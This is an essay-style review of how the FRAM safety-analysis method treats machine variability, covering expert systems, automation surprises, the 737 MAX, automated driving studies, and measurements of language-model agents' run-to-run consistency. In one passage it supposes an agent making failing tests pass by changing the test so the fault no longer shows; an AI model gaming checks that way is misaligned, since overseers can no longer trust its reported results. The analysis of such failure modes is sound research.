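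FRAM users have not all drawn the same conclusion. Slater (2025), in *The FRAM Function as a Turing Machine*, uses the five-part definition of an automaton to describe a FRAM function of any type. Input and Output correspond to the automaton's inputs and outputs, and the other aspects influence what happens inside it. He accepts that the analogy has limits, but objects to describing machines in human terms because this credits them with adaptability that "they do not inherently possess". He gives no evidence for this, although software that could revise its own plans already existed when he was writing in January 2025. The assumption had been safe for so long that he may have seen no need to argue for it.

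### What technicians had to add to an expert system

Expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to problems such as finding a fault, were the machines that came closest to adjusting in the 1980s. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote that the word "expert" should suggest narrow specialisation as well as competence, and that these programs often succeeded because they were narrow.

Their narrowness also made expert systems brittle. They did well on the cases their builders had in mind but failed on cases slightly outside them, often with no warning. An expert system would apply its nearest rule to an unfamiliar case, whereas a doctor can usually tell that a case is unfamiliar and ask a colleague.

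Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, watched technicians use an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system's designers intended it to decide what to check next, and the technician to make the check and enter the result, until the system reached a diagnosis.

In practice the technicians had to do much more. They met conditions that the program did not cover and instructions that left out something they needed to know. Mistakes also sent the diagnosis in the wrong direction, and the program couldn't recover by itself. The technicians had to work out what an instruction must have meant, notice when the program's questions had stopped making sense, and steer it in a more useful direction. Those who took an active part did better than those who only carried out the instructions. Roth and colleagues concluded that designers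 should build such programs to help people reach a decision instead of using people to collect data for the program.

In Jordan's terms, the expert system was consistent and inflexible, and the technicians supplied the flexibility. In FRAM's terms, it is harder to call the program steady, because an Output's precision depends on who has to use it. Suppose the program displays "check the voltage at the connector". On most machines of a certain model, this is all the technician needs. On one that somebody has repaired with a second connector, the same words are ambiguous. The Output is now imprecise because the situation has changed, even though the program did what it always does.

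A machine that never adjusts has a steady Output, as FRAM measures it, only if its conditions stay much the same or whoever uses the Output needs little from it. Unusual cases are normal in fault-finding, because technicians are there when something is already wrong. Hollnagel could reply that a repaired machine with a second connector is outside nominal conditions, so his default that machines are steady doesn't apply, but a diagnostic program that is steady only when nothing unusual happens is not steady in fault-finding.

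The study is good evidence that people compensate for rigid machines, because the researchers saw them do it. It is weaker evidence about machines in general, because it concerned one program of the 1980s, and that program's failure to recover from a mistake doesn't show that others would fail too. A present-day agent in the expert system's place might ask which connector the technician could see, or it might confidently name the wrong one. Someone would have to repeat the observations to find out how much of the adapting the technician would still have to do.

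### The argument from underspecified work

The experience with expert systems fits a more general argument that Hollnagel uses to explain why people must adjust. He doesn't set it out as a list, and he leaves the claim about machines mostly implicit, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can specify work completely in advance, so the actual conditions always differ somewhat from the planned ones.
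2. If the work is to go well, someone or something has to close the gap.
3. Machines act only within what their designers foresaw, so they can't close it.
4. People therefore close it, as individuals, groups and organisations, by adjusting what they do.
5. They have limited time, information and resources, so their adjustments are approximate and their performance varies.

The claim that work is underspecified is about work in general. Hollnagel's slides *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)* (2008) support it by distinguishing tractable from intractable systems. A system is tractable if people know its principles and it stays the same long enough for them to finish describing it. An intractable system changes before the description is complete. He says that many systems of people and technology are now intractable, so their procedures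 never quite match the conditions. *The Human in Control* makes a similar point about joint cognitive systems, that performance has to vary to compensate when a system can't be fully specified.

Hollnagel's remark that people and organisations aren't machines helps less here, because it comes close to assuming the contrast the argument should explain. His 2018 handbook gives a second reason why nobody can specify such systems in detail, which is that they "grow" in ways nobody fully plans. A hospital adds a ward, changes its supplier of syringes and connects its records to another hospital's, and each change makes some existing instructions slightly wrong. This would happen whether nurses or software followed the instructions, so it supports the first claim without assuming anything about machines.

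The need to close the gap is also general, although an organisation can sometimes shrink the gap instead of finding someone to adjust. A factory can make every part the same size so that its robot never has to handle an unusual one, but this kind of standardisation is less practical in an emergency department.

The claim about machines, by contrast, describes the technology of a particular period. In *Research Workshop on Expert Judgment, Human Error, and Intelligent Systems*, written soon after a telephone failure across much of the United States, Silverman reported that "innumerable situations are too ill structured for automation" and that people had to stay involved. For this and related reasons, most workshop participants had no interest in research on replacing people with software.

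Hollnagel and Woods added an explanation in 2005, when they discussed computer interfaces that adapt to their users. They wrote that people adapt to one another easily because they are good models of one another. For example, a nurse can guess what another nurse is worried about because she would worry about it herself. They thought machines were not good models of their users and were unlikely to become so "for the foreseeable future". They expected adaptive machines to fail except in narrow, well-understood kinds of work.

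In 2005, Hollnagel and Woods reasonably expected that machines would not adapt, but their reasoning depended on machines remaining poor at modelling people. That reasoning is now weaker. Developers train a language model to predict text that people wrote, so the model holds far more information than the interfaces of 2005 did about how people ask for things and what they usually mean. It may still misjudge a particular user badly.

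If agents can close some of the gap, people and organisations would no longer be the only ones who adjust. That would change only one claim in the argument, but the consequences are large. The final claim, that adjustments are approximate because time and information are limited, is not specific to people. An agent has limited computing, can take in only so much text, and usually sees only part of the files or conversation that would settle a question. If it adjusts, then by Hollnagel's reasoning its adjustments should also be approximate, and its performance should vary for some of the same reasons a person's does.

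This argument predicts why an agent would vary, but not how much. It also leaves out some sources of human variability that FRAM lists, such as tiredness and illness, which have nothing to do with incomplete instructions. An agent could have its own sources of variability, such as random choices between words, even on a perfectly specified task.

### Automation surprises

A machine can also surprise people without adjusting or varying at all. In 1997 Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings wrote a handbook chapter on automation surprises, which are occasions when automation does something its operators didn't expect, or doesn't do something they did expect. They drew heavily on airline cockpits, where pilots sometimes had to ask what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

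For example, someone types 20 into the heater on Monday and the room stays warm all evening. On Tuesday they type 20 again, but the heater switches off after twenty minutes because a visitor has pressed the mode button. The heater follows its rules both times, but the person doesn't know the mode has changed, so the same action seems to have two different results.

With two modes, a glance at the display is enough to prevent this, but the number of states grows quickly as settings are added. A machine with ten independent on-off settings has 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations, and one with twenty has more than a million. An engineer with the full specification and a record of every setting could still predict what the machine will do, but an operator who has learned only a few common combinations could not. So whether a machine is predictable depends on who is trying to predict it. Baxter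 also allows that cognitive systems engineers often study equipment that is at least partly unpredictable, which he blames on ambiguous design or on users who lack knowledge or training.

Hollnagel and Dekker's most serious example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal accidents. Boeing had added software to make the aircraft handle like earlier versions, and insisted that pilots who flew those versions needed no further training. Neither pilots nor airlines knew the software existed. In both accidents it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to wrong readings from a sensor. The software's rule hadn't changed since the last uneventful flight, but the pilots faced behaviour that they could not anticipate and had little chance to work around.

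It isn't obvious how an analyst should record an automation surprise in FRAM. Technological functions are treated as steady by default, but on the precision scale an Output that misleads the person who has to use it is imprecise, even if the machine followed its rules exactly. The scale seems the better guide here because the pilot's response decides what happens next. The analyst might also record the problem at the function that should have told the pilots about the software, and whose Output never arrived.

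Hollnagel's 2008 slides describe a near miss in which two aircraft passed within 1.6 nautical miles and 400 feet of each other. The air traffic controllers had changed their plan after a handover between sectors, the two sectors had conflicting goals, and time was short. The slides also list "automation surprises (TCAS)" among the difficulties, which presents the machine as one more thing people had to cope with. TCAS is the onboard system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Hollnagel concludes that there was no root cause, only working methods that proved insufficient for an unusual combination of circumstances.

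A user's surprise therefore doesn't by itself show that a language-model agent is variable. The agent may have given different answers to the same request, or it may have responded consistently to something the user overlooked, such as an old instruction in a project file. To tell these apart, someone would have to repeat the request with the same files, earlier conversation and model version. If the results still differ, the differences come from the agent or the software that runs it. If they don't, the surprise came from something the user overlooked, as with the heater's mode button.

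### What the FRAM workshop counted as variability

When Hollnagel was turning these ideas into a method, he discussed mostly human sources of variability. *FRAM 2009 Impressions (2009)*, informal notes from the third FRAM workshop, lists six factors from his opening talk: inherent, social, contextual, ingenuity and creativity, organisational, and external. Inherent, contextual and external factors can apply to a pump, but social factors and creativity do not seem to. The notes also say that functions depend on one another because people work in a social system.

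Hollnagel's slides from the previous year have a similar slant, although they use the neutral word "entity" for whoever performs a function. When the same entity performs two functions, he expects variability to come from habit, outside pressures, a mismatch between resources and demands, and the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. When different entities perform them, he adds working methods, expectations, misunderstood signals and miscommunication. These are typical problems between human colleagues, but several would also make sense for two language-model agents that pass work to each other, since one can misread the other's message or assume that the other has already checked something.

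Another session at the workshop, on modelling air traffic control, dealt with machines more directly. According to the notes, a function that a computer carries out "has little flexibility", while one that an organisation carries out has more. This is the same contrast that Jordan drew, but with the organisation in place of the person. The contrast was easy to keep because the participants, though they agreed that they should model functions, found that they tended to model a person's activity. An analyst who pictures a controller at a desk will think of tiredness, habits and colleagues when asked what might vary.

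Hollnagel also said in his opening talk that tractable systems vary less and that intractable ones need variability in order to work. In his slides, a system is intractable if people only partly know its principles, if describing it takes a long time, and if it changes before they finish. He meant these criteria for whole systems of people and technology, and nobody in 2009 had to apply them to a single piece of software. But they don't depend on what the system is made of, so they could have led to a different view of machines. A large language model meets at least the first two. Its developers can describe how they trained it far more easily than they can explain why it gave a certain answer.

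Some participants had doubts about treating every function in the same way. According to the notes on a discussion of accidents and risk, the common performance conditions, the checklist analysts then used, could hardly capture variability in functions "ranging from technical to organisational". The notes also record the question of whether functions should be sensitive to the distinction between people, technology and organisations "or anything else", but no answer to it.

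## FRAM studies in which the technology varied

Early FRAM users had to analyse machines whose Output varied, although they tended to think of computers as inflexible. Patriarca and colleagues counted 193 publications on the method up to August 2019. Aviation was by far the most common subject, and its equipment can wear out, receive bad data or confuse the crew. Thirteen authors account for 80 of those publications, so much of the evidence comes from a small community.

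It helps to separate four reasons why a machine's Output may vary:

- Wear, when a part degrades with use.
- Conditions outside the design, when the machine meets a situation its designers did not plan for.
- Upstream inputs, when the machine works as intended but receives late, wrong or changing information.
- Design that users cannot follow, when the machine keeps to its rules but the people relying on it can't tell what it will do.

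Hollnagel covers variation from wear, unsuitable conditions and upstream inputs. Automation surprises come from designs that users can't follow, while the machine itself behaves consistently.

### A worn part

Alaska Airlines flight 261 is an example of wear. The aircraft, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. Its horizontal stabiliser, a small wing on the tail that controls the aircraft's pitch, tilts when a long screw turns inside a nut. Investigators concluded that the aircraft lost pitch control because the nut's threads failed in flight, according to *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. They attributed the failure to excessive wear from insufficient lubrication, a finding quoted in *Sequential Human Error and Loss of Human Life* (2007).

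Woltjer and Hollnagel (2007), in *The Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Accident*, applied the early version of FRAM to the crash. They argued that variability in design, certification, maintenance, safety culture, economic factors and human performance combined to cause it. They kept the three categories but attributed the functions to "joint human, technical, and organizational systems", so the worn nut was only one of several contributors. Patriarca (2021), in *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management*, similarly says that people had come to accept the underlying practices as normal over many years.

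The case fits Hollnagel's later default that technology is steady, which assumes nominal conditions. A nut without enough grease is not working under nominal conditions, so an analyst who knew about the lubrication would have had a reason to expect variability. But the stabiliser had presumably moved as the pilots asked on nearly every earlier flight. An analyst who watched its Output for a month would have seen a steady function, and would have had to look at how the airline maintained it to find the warning signs.

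Woltjer and Hollnagel also knew which part had failed before they began, as accident analysts usually do, so their study can't show whether the method would have picked out the stabiliser in advance. They didn't have to override a default either, because FRAM still used its checklist of conditions.

### Machines that stayed steady while the work around them varied

In software development, the three types sometimes serve a slightly different purpose. For example, Oda, Kusakabe and colleagues use FRAM diagrams in *VDM-SL in action* to work out what a new program should do before specifying it in VDM-SL, a formal language for describing exactly how software must behave. The paper appears in Macedo and Pierce's *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022).

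They sort activities by who performs them and expect human activities to depart from plans more than technological ones, and organisational activities most of all. This is simpler than Hollnagel's version, in which organisations vary greatly but seldom. It puts the three types on one scale and leaves out how quickly each one changes.

Their example starts with a team that must review every piece of code. A programmer writes the code, a reviewer checks it and writes a report, and a quality control team uses the reports to advise reviewers. Waiting for a review could hold up the programmers. The team then adds an automated style checker, which lists passages of new code that look badly written. Quality control reads the list and requests a review only for suspicious code. In FRAM terms, the request becomes a Precondition of reviewing.

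The technological label suits the style checker well. Given the same code and rules, it should produce the same report, so any differences between reports come from upstream inputs. The checker still changes everybody else's work, because quality control now has to decide which warnings deserve a reviewer's time. The variability that matters has therefore moved to a human or organisational function. If the team sets its threshold too high, bad but tidy code may never reach a reviewer.

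Oda and colleagues also use the label to identify the activities that the new software will perform, which developers then specify formally. Calling an activity technological here nearly implies that someone can write down what it should return, which is a good reason to expect it to vary little. This suggests checking whether developers could write such a specification for other software. They can specify a style checker rule by rule, but not a program that has to judge whether code is well designed. Oda and colleagues' example is only an illustration, however, and they didn't measure how much any activity varied.

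In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses give drugs through "smart" pumps in a 20-bed intensive care unit in England. A nurse enters the rate, time and dose, and the pump compares them with limits in a drug library. Staff wanted to know how automated and autonomous technology could help, so clinicians and safety specialists met roughly monthly from September 2018 to May 2019 and built a FRAM model with 38 functions.

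The variability Furniss and colleagues highlighted came mostly from people dealing with conflicting demands. In an emergency, a nurse might give a drug on a doctor's spoken order, before anyone had written a prescription. Nurses also varied in how thoroughly they double-checked doses, and sometimes used a place on the body that showed early signs of infection. Furniss and colleagues treated these adjustments as neither good nor bad in themselves, because the staff could not easily remove the conflicts behind them.

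Upstream inputs could still make the pumps vary, for example if a nurse misheard a spoken order and entered a wrong dose that was within the limits. Furniss and colleagues coloured the functions in their diagram by area of activity, such as preparing the infusion or monitoring the patient, not by whether a person or a machine performed them. They also deliberately left out ordinary failure modes, such as omitting an action or doing the right thing to the wrong object, because they wanted to treat variability as potentially useful. That was reasonable for studying nurses, but it would also tend to exclude a faulty pump. The study is therefore weak evidence that the pumps were steady.

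### Giving control back to a driver

Variability in a machine can matter most when it stops performing its function and a person has to take over. In *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hirose (2020) simulated this for conditional driving automation, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions but the driver must take control when prompted. He concluded that drivers must stay involved even if the car does most of the driving.

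Two of the four reasons for variability apply here. The car hands over control when it can no longer handle the driving, often because conditions are outside its design, and a driver who hasn't followed what it was doing may not understand the situation in time. Hirose points out that automation can still confuse pilots, who are professionals, whereas most people who buy an automated car are novices.

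His simulations depended less on type labels than on the conditions in which each function takes place. He scored these conditions with fuzzy logic, then calculated how functions affect one another. This let him study how a situation changes over time, which is difficult with a fixed label. In a separate simulation of an air crash, he argued that a division of work between people and machines can stop being valid as circumstances change, even if each started with the tasks it was good at.

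Simulated results depend on the conditions and couplings the modeller chooses, so Hirose's work shows how a handover could go wrong but not how often one does. Measuring the frequency would require observing actual drivers.

### Human and automated drivers side by side

*Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021) compared a human driver with an automated one when overtaking on a country road, a common cause of serious accidents in Germany. In the scenario, a driver in a hurry is behind a car travelling at 80 kilometres per hour, where the limit is 100, and wants to pass. Traffic is approaching, and a third car is following. The road is straight and dry, and the weather is sunny.

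Their model has 285 functions, 210 of them in the foreground, and 799 couplings. They began with a published analysis of driving tasks, then added what they learned by watching and interviewing ten people in a driving simulator. Seven human factors experts checked the model. It covers all four road users, since the other drivers may have to slow down or make room.

Grabbe and colleagues used the same model for human and automated drivers and changed only the variability of each function. They argued that a FRAM model should treat people and automation as "equivalent producers of functions". They therefore sorted the driving functions into perception (such as watching the road), cognition (such as judging whether it is safe to pass), action (such as slowing down) and whole manoeuvres, rather than into human and technological functions. They kept a technical category for equipment such as the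 steering wheel, which is the same whoever is driving.

They then gave every function's Output a score for timing and another for precision, and multiplied the two:

| Timing | Score | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | Precise | 1 |
| Too early | 2 | Acceptable | 3 |
| Too late | 4 | Imprecise | 5 |
| Not at all | 5 | | |

If a driver corrects the steering on time in 90% of cases and too late in 10%, the timing score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. If the result is precise in 20% of cases and acceptable in 80%, the precision score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6. The function then scores 1.3 × 2.6 = 3.38 out of a possible 25. The researchers doubled this score where they expected the next function to amplify the variability and halved it where they expected the next function to dampen it. They also gave more weight to functions with many or important connections.

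The automated driver had the higher overall variability. The difference was greatest while the driver was still following the car in front and deciding whether to pass.

| | Human driver | Automated driver |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with high variability | 5 | 25 |
| Share of functions rated critical, for combining variability with influence on the system | 19% | 26% |
| Functions ranked as the main risks | 23 | 22 |
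| What those risks mostly involve | Actions and whole manoeuvres, with no perception | Perception and cognition |
| Example of a critical function | Keeping a safe distance | Observing oncoming traffic |

The automated driver was worse than human drivers at some things, but it was steadier at keeping a suitable speed and distance, and slightly steadier overall while swerving out, merging and settling back into the lane. Grabbe and colleagues therefore advised against automating the whole manoeuvre. They suggested that people do most of the work while following and passing, that automation do most of it in the other stages, and that the two share 12% of functions. They explicitly based this division on Fitts's approach, but worried that splitting up a well-practised skill might lose information at every handover.

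### How far the driving result goes

The scores do not quite measure steadiness, though they seem to contradict the expectation that machines are steadier than people. A function whose Output is always late and imprecise scores 4 × 5 = 20. One whose Output is on time and precise half the time, and late and imprecise the other half, scores only 2.5 × 3 = 7.5, so it is rated as much less variable even though its Output varies more.

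FRAM itself is partly responsible, because the wave in its software marks poor Outputs as well as unpredictable ones. The wave is useful for finding places where the next function will have to cope with a problem, but less useful for deciding whether machines are steady, because a predictably poor machine gets one too.

The data on people and on automation also came from different sources. For people, Grabbe and colleagues ran a second simulator study in which 30 participants drove each of the four vehicles three times. They could observe steering and braking fairly well, but not most perception and judgement, so they interviewed 30 drivers about how often they did each thing late or imprecisely. Little public data existed for automation, so they asked twelve experts to pick the single most likely timing and precision for each function, with six experts answering each of two questionnaires.

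A spread of answers therefore means different things for human and automated drivers. If three experts choose "on time" and three choose "too late", the calculation treats the automated driver as late half the time, even though each expert may think it always behaves the same way and they only disagree about which way. The human figures could instead understate variability, because drivers may not notice their own lapses. Drivers who never see a hazard are unlikely to report that they saw it late, which might help explain why the analysis found no major risks from human drivers' perception.

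Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge that drivers know little about their own limits, that they had to rely on expert opinion about automation, and that nobody has yet tested their weights empirically. They also compared the results with accident statistics. Overtaking despite oncoming traffic causes 42% of fatal overtaking accidents on German country roads, more than any other cause, and the automated driver scored badly on the functions needed to avoid it. This supports their choice of important functions more than it supports any particular score. Grabbe (2023) later told a meeting of FRAM users that a FRAM model can be calibrated rather than validated.

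The study is more convincing about where the automated driver's problems come from. The function of observing oncoming traffic receives variable Outputs from six other functions and feeds eleven more. Five of those run at the same time as the observation, and their results go into the decision whether it is safe to overtake. Small errors could therefore combine at the point where a mistake would be most dangerous. Upstream inputs matter here, though many come from other functions of the same automated driver.

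But the experts also rated the functions themselves poorly, and the other reasons for variability don't explain that very well. The scenario doesn't involve wear, and a straight, dry, sunny road doesn't look like an unusual condition, unless overtaking was itself beyond the technology of the time. The simplest explanation may be that the experts thought automated cars were not yet good enough at the job. Hollnagel's rule about nominal conditions doesn't really allow for this, because it assumes that a machine works well in the conditions it was built for.

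### Varying without finding another way

These studies give some support to the objection that machines' Outputs aren't always steady, contrary to one half of the machine-invariance assumption. They provide much less evidence about the other half, that machines don't adjust how they work. The nut on flight 261 wore down without responding to anything. The style checker applies its rules to whatever code it is given, and a smart pump can at most reject a dose that falls outside limits somebody has set.

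The automated car comes closest to adjusting. It can pass when the road is clear, wait behind the other car when it isn't, or abandon the manoeuvre and return to its lane, but the model lists all of these options in advance. Grabbe and colleagues assumed that both drivers perform the same functions. They needed this assumption to make the comparison fair, but it meant that the drivers could differ only in how well and how promptly they performed each function. The study therefore couldn't have found a new way of overtaking even if a car had used one.

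They mostly discuss adaptation by people. They mention that drivers may go faster when a car has better brakes, which cancels some of the benefit, and that new functions will appear once people and automation work together. They don't consider a machine that itself changes the task. That omission was sensible for cars in 2021, because designers want cars to drive in a limited number of approved ways.

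A language-model agent can do a task in more ways than the car could. Asked to make a failing program pass its tests, it might correct the program, replace a library, or change the test so that the fault no longer shows. Each approach needs different functions with different couplings, and changing the test may produce an Output that looks on time and precise to whoever receives it. An analyst who gave the agent one fixed set of functions and rated their timing and precision, as Grabbe and colleagues did for the car, could miss these differences.

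## How much a language-model agent's output varies

Hollnagel's rule about nominal conditions gives a fairly clear test of whether the technological label fits a language-model agent. If the agent is like other machines, its variability should stay potential as long as conditions are nominal. Someone who gives it the same job twice, with the same files and tools and nothing broken, should get much the same result.

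Other software often passes this test because someone required it to. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same outputs. The US nuclear regulator sets response times for reactor computers. Agent developers have mostly tried to get more tasks right rather than to make agents more predictable.

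### Choosing the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a simplified example in which a customer service agent has four possible next steps:

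| Next step | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the agent would look up the order about 64 times in 100 and deny the request about twice, even though the customer's message was the same each time.

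The software can instead always take the most probable token, which is roughly what people mean by "temperature zero". Even random draws are repeatable in principle, because they come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. Hydari and Iqbal therefore call it imprecise to describe a model as inherently random. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, disagree and list randomness among the "pathologies" that agents inherit from language models. They give an argument but no measurements, and Hydari and Iqbal seem to be right about the mechanism. But most people who use an agent rely on a service that somebody else has configured, and they can't make its output repeatable.

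### Why temperature zero is not enough

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. Horace He explained why in September 2025, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. In He's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

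A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. This changes the tokens' scores only slightly, but if two tokens are nearly tied, a slight change can swap their ranking. The model then continues from a different text.

Horace He's team sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

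Both are true, and as Outputs they are equally precise for someone who only wants to know roughly where Feynman was born. Different wording alone therefore doesn't show that an Output varies in FRAM's sense.

The team then replaced the calculations that depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate speed test, a set of requests that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix in other software, and two separate training runs of a smaller model gave identical results with it. An organisation that runs its own model can therefore remove this source of variation if it accepts slower answers.

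In FRAM's terms, server load is an exogenous source of variability because it is part of the conditions in which the agent works. He points out that the server is deterministic, since it would always respond the same way to exactly the same set of requests from all its users. A single user can't see the other requests, though, so the result looks random to them.

### How a small difference grows

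A different token often changes only the phrasing in a chat, but it can matter more in an agent, which acts on what it writes. Hydari and Iqbal describe a cycle in which the model writes some text, the surrounding program interprets it as an action, a tool returns a result, and the result is added to what the model reads before writing again.

In one of their examples, an agent searches a database for customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. The requests differ by a few tokens but return different customers, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on which list it has.

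Longer jobs give an agent more opportunities to depart from an earlier run. If each of 32 steps had a 99% chance of going the same way as before, all 32 would do so about 72% of the time (0.99³²). With a 95% chance per step, the figure is 19%. These figures estimate only how often the agent would repeat its route. It might still reach the same result by a different route, for example by reading the same three files in a different order and then making the same correction. The mechanism explains why an agent's results could vary widely, but it doesn't establish that they do.

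### Repeating the same task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured this variation for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer service worker who can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where possible. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer that setting.

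They scored how consistently an agent succeeded or failed at a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results, averaged over the two sets of tasks:

| Measure | Range across the 15 agents |
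|---|---|
| Consistency of success or failure | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Consistency in the types of action | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Consistency in cost, time and similar resources | 0.68 to 0.81 |

These figures replace those in an earlier version of the paper, which used a formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero.

With five attempts per task, an average score of 0.87 means that an agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for roughly 14% to 20% of tasks, depending on how evenly successes and failures were split. An average score of 0.55 means mixed results on roughly 47% to 70% of tasks. Even the most consistent agent therefore had mixed results on perhaps one task in six, with no deliberate changes between attempts.

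The agents mostly used the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Their resource use also varied, by very roughly 20% to 40% of the average. This affects the timing of the Output as well as its precision, so someone waiting for it can't easily tell when it will arrive.

Consistency has improved little over two years of new models, even though accuracy has risen steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

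An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for consistency, because it usually failed at the same tasks. Unlike Grabbe and colleagues' scoring of the automated car, the Princeton measure separates predictable failure from unpredictable results. That makes it a fairer test of whether a machine is consistent, though it is less useful for deciding whether to use the machine.

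Results on a longer task are similar. In April 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported on ten attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at the same 32-step exercise on a simulated company network. The model finished three times and completed 22 steps on average, which implies that the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. Its score by the Princeton formula is 0.16, close to the bottom of the scale. In May AISI reported that a later version finished six times out of ten, so it succeeded more often but scored lower for consistency (0.04).

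With only ten attempts, three successes could plausibly come from a model that finishes anywhere from 7% to 65% of the time. But for a function that depends on the finished exercise, the Output was sometimes complete and sometimes missing, so it ranged over most of Hollnagel's timing scale.

Unlike a pump, an agent has no rated limit, and a task it sometimes finishes isn't plainly beyond it. This weakens a reply Hollnagel could make, that the exercise was too hard for the model. He already lists overloading as an exogenous source of variability, so the attempts would then fall outside nominal conditions. Agents also can't reliably identify tasks that are too hard for them. Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 agents how confident they were after each task, and measured how well the answers separated successes from failures. The agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than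 guessing.

### A few unsteady tasks

Most of the variation may come from a minority of tasks, which an average doesn't show. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of an agent based on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, on 87 tasks. The results varied on 25.3% of them. The standard deviation across repeats was 0.007 for the median task and 0.350 for the tasks that varied. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

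On most tasks the agent looked as consistent as an ordinary machine, often because it failed every time. On the others, the result of one run didn't reliably predict the next. The researchers also repeated 50 of the 87 tasks in a separate test with the same configuration, and results varied on 23 of them (46%). A random sample of 50 would have included about 13 such tasks. Perhaps the 50 included more than their share of difficult cases, but the gap is also a reason not to trust a single estimate of how much an agent varies.

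*ResearchGym* (2026), a test in which agents try to improve on published AI research, shows the same unevenness on longer work. On one task, the agent completed 16.67% of the sub-tasks in every run. On another, it averaged 27.76% with a standard deviation of 48.15, which is consistent with one run completing five of six sub-tasks and two runs completing none. Overall, the agent beat the existing method on the main sub-task in only one of 15 runs.

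Not all of this variation comes from the agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that operate ordinary computer programs, distinguishes randomness while a task is running, differences in how the agent behaves, and ambiguity in the task. A FRAM analyst would count the ambiguity as upstream variability, from whichever function produces the instructions. If a request to "tidy up the spreadsheet" could mean two things, the agent may reasonably do one on the first run and the other on the next.

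Rabanser and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by giving agents several paraphrases of each instruction. The agents kept 76% to 96% of their original accuracy. Most models lost little on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense. Several lost more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different web search.

### The same model in different software

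An agent's output also depends on its harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, which tools it has and what it keeps from earlier steps. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results in two harnesses on a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter test also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

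The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the lower scores were misleading, but ARC Prize's later test found the same kind of gap.

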